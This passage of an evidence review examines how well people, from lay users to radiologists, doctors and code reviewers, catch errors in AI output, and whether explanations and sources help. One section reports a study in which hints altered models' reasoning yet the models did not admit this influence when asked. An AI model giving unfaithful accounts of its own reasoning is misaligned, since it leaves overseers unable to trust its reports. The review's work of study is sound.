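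People who missed an error trusted the explanation almost as much as people trusted sound ones, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who flagged the error gave an average of 1.99. Omissions were the errors people were most likely to miss while still reporting strong agreement or trust. This happened in 27.5% of cases with an omission, about twice the rate for the other errors.

Wording had a smaller effect. Participants flagged an error in 50.4% of explanations that used words such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% of those that used words such as "definitely" and "obvious". The averages seem to include the sound explanations, so confident wording may have prevented some false alarms as well as hidden some errors, but it doesn't show whether a step is missing.

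Park and colleagues also looked at the explanations that six AI models wrote for 200 scenarios without any planted errors. Omissions were the most common fault. The overall detection rate depends on how common each type of error is. At the rates in the table, people would flag about 58% of faulty explanations if the three types were equally common, but about 45% if 80% had an omission and 10% had each of the other types.

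When Park and colleagues used the same six models as checkers, the models detected omissions less often than the other errors. The instructions made a large difference. In one comparison, a checker told only to find errors caught 31% of the omissions. With a list of the types of error to look for, it caught 79%. It also flagged 20% of sound explanations under either instruction. When asked specifically about missing premises, it caught 90% of the omissions but flagged half of the sound explanations. If 10 out of 100 explanations had an omission, a user of this last check would get nine useful warnings and 45 false ones. Nobody has yet tested whether a similar list would help people as much as it helped the models.

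### Short answers and summaries

Park and colleagues compared kinds of error, while Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing kinds of answer. The second study gave each of 162 members of the public information that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Participants marked five answers per article as correct or incorrect. Two were short facts (where the study took place and what digital technology it used). The other three were lists or summaries of the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong.

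A third of the participants could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs that a search program had ranked as most relevant to the answer, and the rest saw an explanation from an AI model. This last group believed the model had checked the answer, but the researchers had told it to justify the answer whether or not it was right. Even so, its output sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong.

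Irons and colleagues report how often people judged correctly and how often they accepted an answer. Given that 30% of the answers were wrong, those two numbers are enough to calculate the approximate detection and false-alarm rates.

| Help | Judged correctly | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 86% | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three paragraphs | 83% | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
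| AI explanation | 81% | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

The overall scores barely differ, and the differences were not statistically significant, but the groups made very different mistakes. People who read the AI explanation accepted nearly every answer, so they did well on the right answers and badly on the wrong ones. About 79% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 89% for people with the full article and 70% for someone who accepted every answer without checking.

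These detection rates are far higher than the 20% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, at least for people who had the article or parts of it. Participants' only task here was to check, and the researchers dropped the results for any article where a participant had hardly opened the help. The experiment therefore leaves out most people who wouldn't have checked, and shows what happens when people look at a relevant source.

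Irons and colleagues also compared the short facts with the lists and summaries. This comparison was exploratory, as they had not designed the study to test it. People judged the summaries less accurately and were less sure of their judgements. With short facts, the kind of help made no detectable difference to accuracy. With summaries, people who had the full article did better than those who had the AI explanation. The explanation led people to accept too much mainly when they were judging summaries.

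The pattern fits the idea that answers become harder to check as they draw on more of a source. One wrong answer placed a Scottish study in Alberta, an error readers could catch by checking the right paragraph. According to a summary of the same study, feeding predators had raised the breeding success of the capercaillie, a large grouse, by 35% and cut sightings of predators by 70%. In the article, the share of nests lost to predators had fallen from 53% to 22%, and the number of chicks per hen had risen by 130%. To reject the summary, a reader had to find several figures in the article and make sure that the summary's figures did not appear elsewhere in it.

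Even so, the summaries are only slightly closer to inferences than stored facts are. Readers could check a summary using one short article, and they never had to decide whether the study's conclusion was justified. The summaries were also longer than the short facts and concerned different questions, so length or subject could explain part of the difference. There were only two short questions and three longer ones about three articles, so a few unusually hard items could have shifted the averages.

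### Problems people can't solve

Most of these experiments used errors that ordinary people could have caught with some care. One exception was a question in the calculator experiments, where LaCour and colleagues asked students to simplify −5.25² without rigging the calculator's answer. By convention, the minus sign applies after the squaring, so the result is negative, but only 7 of 120 students in the second experiment got it right. Most multiplied 5.25 by itself and reported a positive number because they thought the two minus signs cancelled out. Checking the multiplication again would not have helped them, because they didn't know the rule.

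Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, looked at a wider range of difficulty among students and staff at a German university campus. They surveyed 21, 36 and 23 volunteers in three rounds over about six months. Each round included four mathematical problems, from calculating a simple percentage to finding the best solution under several constraints. Accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest problem to 47.8% on the hardest.

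On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who had solved it. The share who thought they could prove their solution correct was about 14 points lower than the share who believed it was. Some people therefore seem to have accepted a solution they knew they could not confirm, which is roughly the patient's position with the ibuprofen advice.

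The study can't show that ChatGPT caused any of this. It had no control group working without AI, and Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests on their small samples. People working without AI also make more mistakes on harder problems. Only those who had used ChatGPT answered the questions about belief and proof, so the gap between belief and accuracy may partly come from comparing different groups of people.

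## Does knowing the subject let people catch the errors?

If checking a conclusion takes the same skill as reaching it, a radiologist should catch mistakes in reading scans that a patient would miss, and a radiologist with 20 years of practice should catch more than a beginner. Researchers have tested this by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose.

### Wrong advice about scans

Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. With each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

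*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature of a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in the vessel that can burst. The table shows how often readers rated the mammograms correctly and how often they rated the brain scans with false AI findings as unremarkable.

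| Readers' experience | Mammograms, right suggestion | Mammograms, wrong suggestion | Brain scans, without AI | Brain scans, with false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In both experiments, the most experienced readers resisted wrong advice best. But even they misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The suggestions may not have caused all of these mistakes, since the two mammogram columns cover different X-rays and some of the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been hard to rate anyway. The brain-scan columns cover the same scans, but each percentage is based on only 30 ratings.

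Without AI, the least experienced readers of the brain scans did as well as the most experienced. They could often reach the right answer, but they gave it up when the AI gave a different one. Perhaps the experienced readers had seen enough harmless variations in blood vessels to recognise what the AI had mistaken for an aneurysm. If so, catching an error can take more skill than reaching the right answer unaided, as Osano found with mathematical proofs.

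Sánchez warns against applying the mammogram figures directly to hospitals. The AI was simulated, no patient's health depended on the ratings, and systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. A more reliable aid would also make experience look less valuable. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the figures in the table imply overall scores of about 71% for the most experienced radiologists and 62% for the least experienced. If only 2% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, the scores would be about 82% and 79%, so a hospital comparing the two groups in ordinary use could easily conclude that experience hardly matters.

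### Wrong diagnoses

Making a diagnosis draws on more kinds of information than rating one image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors got unaltered advice, and the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

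Three other doctors graded the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. Participants with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with the planted errors, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors, an adjusted gap of 18 points.

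Those averages understate the effect of the wrong answers. If they cover all six cases, and both groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, doctors given altered advice chose the right diagnosis about 62% of the time on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of these doctors had not read the wrong advice. Still, the doctors were right far more often than lay people who were given a chatbot's wrong answers to simple puzzles.

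The trial can't show whether the course helped because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had taken it. The problem also isn't specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

In a larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 153 primary care doctors each saw 12 photographs of skin conditions along with an AI's diagnoses, about a fifth of which were wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, which seems at first to show that doctors are nearly immune to its errors. Members of the public did much worse when the AI was wrong, but the two groups aren't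 directly comparable because the public had an easier task, telling melanoma from harmless moles.

The doctors' steady accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems that they caught the AI's errors. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor who replaces a wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI has failed to catch an error, but is no less accurate.

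Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the doctors did. This is better evidence that experience helps, because both groups saw the same kind of cases. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that, across the study, the people who deferred most to the AI also did worst without it.

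How well doctors resisted the AI's errors also depended on when they saw its answer. Xu and colleagues had some participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and showed the AI's diagnosis to others from the start. When the AI was wrong, both doctors and members of the public did worse if they had seen its diagnosis first. Doctors who see the AI's answer first may never work out their own diagnosis to compare it with, and then their training does little to help them catch the error.

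### Errors that medical knowledge doesn't expose

Some mistakes don't conflict with anything a doctor knows. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked doctors to treat 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

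In the first experiment, which included 105 doctors with an average of 13 years in practice, the labels were uninformative because 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors could have discovered this by comparing recoveries in the two labelled groups, but they generally kept trusting the labels and, on average, rated the AI as more reliable than not. In a second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors didn't realise this.

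Members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version of the task. Because the disease was fictitious, the doctors could not use their medical training or experience to recognize a wrong label. They had to count results and compare them fairly, which is a different skill. Expertise therefore helps people catch errors that conflict with what they know, but it may add little when an error shows up only in a pattern of outcomes.

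Doctors can also miss things they are able to see. In a small eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without the AI. The readers could find many of these cancers on their own, but presumably searched less carefully where the AI had marked nothing. Like the patient whose aid left out diuretics, they had to notice something the aid had not mentioned.

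Sánchez suggests that the form of an aid's output affects how much it helps experts. In colonoscopy, AI marks a spot on the screen and the doctor looks at it. In one trial with 685 patients, this raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a trial with 50 doctors, those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult cases and those who couldn't scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

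The doctors with GPT-4 evidently did not benefit from many of the good answers it could give. They may have rejected correct answers that contradicted their first impressions (a high false-alarm rate), or they may have written poor questions and never received those answers. Because the trial did not measure which of these happened, and the two trials differed in much more than how easily doctors could check the output, Sánchez presents the explanation as a hypothesis.

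### Programmers with too much to review

Programmers submit each change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. Reviewers have the relevant skill, but AI tools can produce changes faster than reviewers can read them.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. The average rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Not all of the increase was due to AI. The paper's main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

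The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, but this doesn't show that reviewers were catching errors as well as before, because they were reviewing much less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to deal with and approved many more of them without comment.

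A fault leads to a reversal only if someone notices it and then decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The share of changes that developers reverse is therefore roughly

(share with a fault) × (share of faults noticed) × (share of noticed faults undone).

If 4% of changes are faulty, and developers notice half of the faulty changes and undo half of those they notice, they will reverse 1% of all changes. If the faulty share doubles to 8% but developers notice only a quarter of the faulty changes, and still undo half of those, they will also reverse 1%. These numbers are invented, but the second case could happen when fewer people read the code. Security holes that nobody has found do not appear in the figures.

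A steady rate of reversals makes it unlikely that there was a surge of failures so obvious that developers had to withdraw the changes at once. Similarly, He and colleagues read it as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They acknowledge that developers may have used AI for safer changes, and that the measure misses many defects and any code that will be hard to maintain.

Their other checks gave mixed results. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or for new ones in AI-written code. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature. Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code without scrutiny. Compared with other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones received about 9%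 more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to approval.

The decline in reviewing extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. For both kinds, reviewers eventually wrote about half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024. This drop could reflect less careful reading or better code.

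On the other hand, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. More rounds could mean that reviewers found more faults, or that the AI needed more attempts to fix each one. None of these studies measured programmers' detection rate, which would require planting known faults in AI-written code and counting how many the reviewers found.

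Scientists may soon have the same shortage of expert attention, because a biologist may be able to judge one proposed experiment but not hundreds a week. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats validating a coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the most urgent question for science funders and policymakers. It also raises the question of how to keep peer review working.

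### Does using an aid wear away the skill?

The checker's skill, treated as fixed so far, might instead depend on how much they use the aid. Someone who hands over a task gets less practice at it and may then catch fewer of the aid's errors. If they see fewer errors, they have less reason to do the task themselves, so they practise even less. In the studies of doctors, less experienced people were worse at resisting wrong advice, which supports the link between less practice and catching fewer errors. There is much less evidence that using an aid leads to a loss of skill.

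*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the main study of that step in medicine. Four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths during colonoscopies, and switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of six points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

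The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it.

There are several reasons to hesitate before calling this a loss of skill:

- Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Including examinations with AI, the number in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.
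- The largest drops were at the two clinics that had found the most adenomas beforehand. Unusually high figures tend to fall back towards the average by themselves.
- The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do much of their looking, so they could not tell whether examinations had become hurried.

Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the drop remained. The later group also had more men, who tend to have more adenomas, so that difference should have raised the rate. But the groups may have differed in other ways that the adjustment didn't cover.

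The results with AI switched on raise a further doubt. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics had AI. If the patients had been the same and only unaided skill had declined, we would expect the AI to make up at least some of the loss, and in most trials it raises detection above what doctors achieve alone. The low figure could mean that doctors had become less attentive even with the AI on, but a change in patients or workload could also explain it. After adjustment, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

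Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in skill over a few months, so an unrelated trend probably didn't cause the drop. But by the same reasoning, the doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise adenomas. A change in their habits of attention seems more plausible, and it might reverse quickly if the clinics removed the AI. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out.

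A real decline would matter when the AI fails to mark a growth, because the doctor then has to find it unaided. It wouldn't show directly that the doctors had become worse at rejecting the AI's false alarms, because the study measured only what they found without the AI.

### People who never learned

Budzyń's doctors had decades of skill before they started using an aid. A student who has used one from the beginning may have no such skill to lose, so comparing their performance over time wouldn't reveal a decline. To find out how much skill the aid has kept students from developing, researchers need a second group that learns without it.

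Vicente (2025) reports an experiment in which 86 medical students classified simulated tissue samples for a fictitious disease. Some had advice from a simulated AI that was accurate except for one type of sample, which it always got wrong. The others had no help. Everyone then classified new samples alone. Students who had received the advice made more mistakes on the type the AI got wrong, both while they had its advice and afterward.

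These students seem to have learned the AI's error as part of the subject, so they would tend to judge the same mistake correct if they met it again. An experienced doctor whose attention has slipped can recover the old skill with practice, but these students would first have to discover that what they had learned was wrong. Because the disease was invented, they couldn't check the advice against a textbook or ask a teacher, as students learning about a real disease can.

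A similar problem may develop more slowly in programming. He et al. cite research showing that experienced developers still have most of the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code, and that access to AI widens their lead over novices. Many experienced developers learned by writing and repairing code themselves. If beginners now do less of that, a company could keep catching errors at a high rate while its senior staff remain, then lose that ability over the years as they retire, even though no individual programmer became less skilled.

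## Do explanations and sources make reasoning checkable?

Training someone to catch an aid's mistakes takes years. It would be quicker for the aid to supply something that makes its answers easier to check, and chatbots already add an explanation to almost every answer and links to many. Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Most research on explanations aimed instead to show people how an AI system reached its conclusion.

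Fok and Weld compared 29 tasks from earlier studies in which people made decisions with an AI's advice and explanations. They asked whether people and AI together did better than either did alone. This standard is demanding, but a lower one could mislead, because people who are worse at a task than the AI will improve just by agreeing with everything it says. To outperform the AI, they have to catch some of its errors without rejecting too many of its right answers.

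Fok and Weld judged that the explanations in 24 of the tasks did not let people verify the answer. In 21 of these, people working with the AI did not outperform both people alone and the AI alone. In the other three they did, but they also did when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the five tasks where explanations did allow verification, people working with the AI always outperformed both.

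Five is a small number, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. Some cases were borderline. For example, two of the studies used written arguments to help people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts, and Fok and Weld judged that only the interactive version allowed verification.

Their best example is a maze. If an AI answers only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check. If it also highlights a path, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. The path is a certificate, like the three clashing exams in the timetable. But most of the explanations in the 24 tasks were lists of influential features. An AI that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime might list age and earlier offences as the most influential. A judge learns something about where the prediction came from, but can't use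 the list to confirm that the prediction is right.

Checking a path can't answer every question about a maze either. If the path crosses a wall, there may still be another way out. Fok and Weld also expect that a path to one exit would hardly help someone who wants to know which of three exits is nearest, but that the shortest paths to all three would help. The person would still have to trust that the AI had not missed a shorter route.

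### When checking takes less effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, used mazes to test whether people check more when checking is easier. They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. Other researchers had blamed overreliance on cognitive biases or misplaced trust.

In their five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits was the real way out. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, any path it gave went through a wall, so a careful participant could always find the error.

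Highlighting the path reduced how often people accepted a wrong exit in the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. The result for small mazes makes sense because people can solve them about as easily as they can follow a line, but Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected an effect in the medium mazes too. Giving the path in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation, presumably because matching the words to the maze was tedious. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

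In an exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue wherever it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. The result is encouraging, but the method is hard to copy outside a maze because the researchers' software had the locations of the walls. To help the patient with the ibuprofen in this way, an aid would have to mark the sentence where its advice goes wrong, and an aid that could do that would presumably give better advice already.

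### Explanations and links from a chatbot

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the kinds of explanation that people now see every day. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions each, with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. Each was a question with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search elsewhere.

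| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links alone raised agreement with right answers but lowered it with wrong ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study, which explains why 78% of people agreed with the wrong answers even without an explanation. This high starting point also left less room for explanations to increase agreement with wrong answers.

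If disagreeing with Theta counts as flagging its answer, people without links flagged right answers more often than wrong ones, and would have done better to accept everything. Links helped, but people given links alone could still barely tell right answers from wrong ones. They flagged about 32% of the wrong answers and about 27% of the right ones. At those rates, 52% of the answers they accepted were right, compared with 50% if they had accepted them all.

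One reason is that people opened a link only about a quarter of the time when links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link rejected its answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. People chose whether to look, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Kim and colleagues found that all the links were real and relevant, which makes them better than many that chatbots supply.

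Explanations seem to have satisfied people's curiosity. When a wrong answer was shown on its own, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time, but adding an explanation cut this to 28%. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

### Evidence on the same screen

People look at evidence far more often when they don't have to leave the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open with a click. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third group got only a restatement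 of the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Of these participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The kind of explanation made no detectable difference to either rate, so explanations did not increase overreliance here, but they did reduce reading. In the group without a real explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

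A few lines of a document were often enough to show whether a claim was true. For example, one claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy that went into building it. According to one document, the original quotation was describing only badly placed windmills, and one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less.

These participants had several advantages over someone using a chatbot at home. They didn't have to find the evidence, and the researchers had told them it was reasonably reliable. They also used fewer verdicts when the AI's certainty was low. The 64% of wrong verdicts that people declined to use is a generous estimate of the detection rate, because people could choose to do more research without having spotted an error.

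Irons and colleagues found that AI explanations made people more reliant on the answers and worse at detecting wrong ones, but in their experiment the explanation replaced the source. Warren and colleagues' participants had both an explanation and the source, and could compare them. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

### Why sources confirm premises more easily than steps

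Even someone who opens every source may be unable to check a conclusion. In an example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on investment research, a report that mentioned Amazon stated that the UK's competition regulator had closed an investigation in February 2024. The page it cited gave the date as 3 November, so anyone who followed the link could find the error. But suppose the report had then recommended Amazon's shares because the investigation was over. The regulator's page could confirm that the investigation was over, but not that this made the shares a good investment.

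Sources mostly record what someone has observed, measured or decided. They usually don't include the reasoning that applies those records to a new case, so the user has no passage to compare that reasoning with, as with the ibuprofen advice.

The exception is when someone has already taken the same step and written it down. If a guideline for doctors covered people with both asthma and mild kidney disease, the patient could compare the aid's advice with it almost as easily as they compared the dose with the leaflet. They would then rely on the guideline for the reasoning, which is probably a good idea.

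A link after a conclusion can hide this difference because it looks the same as a link after a fact. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) points out that AI research agents leave no record of which passages influenced which claims or how they weighed conflicting evidence. *FindLink* (2026) describes a system that assesses connections between scientific findings. It first lists the premises, with the passage each one came from, and treats the connection between them as a separate question. But a model also labels whether each passage supports its premise, so those labels can be wrong too.

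### Does it matter how the aid got its answer?

Michaelian argued that people can judge their own memories partly by how those memories came to mind. An accurate account of how an aid reached its answer might help users judge that answer in a similar way. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Many of them took its explanations as fairly accurate accounts of how it reached its answers, especially when it gave steps or sources. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed.

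Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that includes Warren and colleagues' experiment, Sun (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from whether people find an explanation plausible and whether it helps them do what they want to do. Kim and colleagues' study shows that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The researchers chose Theta's wrong answers first, then asked ChatGPT why each one was correct. The paragraphs it wrote persuaded people, although they could not have been the source of the answers.

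Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can affect the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the reasoning of three models. Over 99% of answers included a particular item without the hints, and the hints lowered that share by 73 to 92 percentage points, depending on the model and the hint. But the models did not reliably report this influence when asked.

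Fok and Weld argue that, for checking a single answer, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets the user verify the answer. A valid path shows that a maze has a way out even if the AI guessed the answer and drew the path afterwards. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) notes that a faithful trace, one that reflects what the model relied on, can still be incorrect. The patient could read an accurate account of how the aid weighed their asthma against their headache and be no better able to tell whether it had weighed them correctly.

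Faithfulness matters more when people can't check the answer and have to judge the method instead. If an aid reports that it compared the advice of three medical bodies, a patient has some reason to trust its recommendation more, but only if it made that comparison.

### Making hidden errors visible

Some explanations help people catch mistakes. Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. A participant who saw only the answer "yes" would have had no figures to compare.

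People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions may explain part of the gap. Most people still accepted the wrong answer despite the contradiction, even though checking the Brazilian figures took only a rough division.

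*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a larger benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers were right 48.5% of the time, while those who also saw its explanations were right 72.5% of the time. The explanations raised people's accuracy from 62.5% to 89.2% when the AI was right, and from 27.5% to 47.5% when it was wrong. These questions normally contain everything needed to answer them, so people could probably check the explanation against the text, as they could with the maze.

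When people can't solve a problem themselves, an aid might still help by including objections to its own answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates AI answers, half of them wrong, to hard exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. Going by the accuracy figures in the paper, people who saw only the answer rejected about 47% of the wrong ones. The figure was 42% for people who also saw an explanation supporting the answer, and 53% for those who saw arguments for and against it. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

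Better models don't necessarily write explanations that are easier to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well readers could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones using its justifications. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to catch. Rewording the justifications didn't help, but on maths problems, pointing out where an answer disagreed with the model's other attempts did. Most of the readers in these tests were AI models standing in for people. In a test with 19 students, the students judged 84% of maths answers correctly without justifications and 81% with them, so the justifications made little difference.

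A contradiction can also be hard to find in reasoning that runs to a hundred steps. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built ReasonDiag, a tool that searches such reasoning for errors. It splits the text into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks factual claims against web pages. To check logic, it uses a language model to translate a step and its premises into formulas, and a separate program to test whether the conclusion follows from them.

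Suppose someone asks a model how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model writes that the launch was in 1992 and subtracts to get 33. The subtraction is correct, so checking only the logic would not reveal the error. A web search can reveal it by showing that the launch was in 1990.

Chen and colleagues tested the tool on 13 examples with 1,171 checkable sentences. It found about 80% of the errors, but only about 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. They accepted the false alarms because users can look at a flagged sentence much faster than they can search the whole text for an error the tool missed. Users can click a flag to see the web evidence or the premises behind it. One mathematics student used these links to trace a wrong answer to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow from the thousands. Sixteen users gave the tool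 an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how many errors the users found with and without it.

ReasonDiag also flags steps that rely on an unstated assumption. These flags cause some of its false alarms, but they could be useful with advice. If the tool flagged the step from most patients to one person with both conditions, the ibuprofen patient would have a good question for a pharmacist, even if they couldn't answer it themselves. But the tool could not flag the missing warning about diuretics, because the reasoning never mentions them.

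## Can users judge an aid's reliability if they miss its errors?

A patient who can't check a piece of medical advice might still rely on an aid because they know it is usually right about medicine. The memory-offloading models assume that people learn how reliable an aid is from experience. But users know only about the errors they notice, and they miss many others.

### What the user sees

Let a be the aid's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. The user flags a share d of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones, so the share of all answers they flag is

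af + (1 − a)d = f + (1 − a)(d − f).

A user who counts every flagged answer as an error and every other answer as correct will estimate the aid's accuracy as 1 minus the share of answers flagged. If the user flags a share d of wrong answers and a share f of right ones, a fall of 10 percentage points in true accuracy lowers the estimate by 10 × (d − f) points. A perfect checker, with a d of 1 and an f of 0, sees the full fall. Someone who flags 40% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones sees a fall of 2.5 points. If d and f are equal, the estimate stays the same however accurate the aid is.

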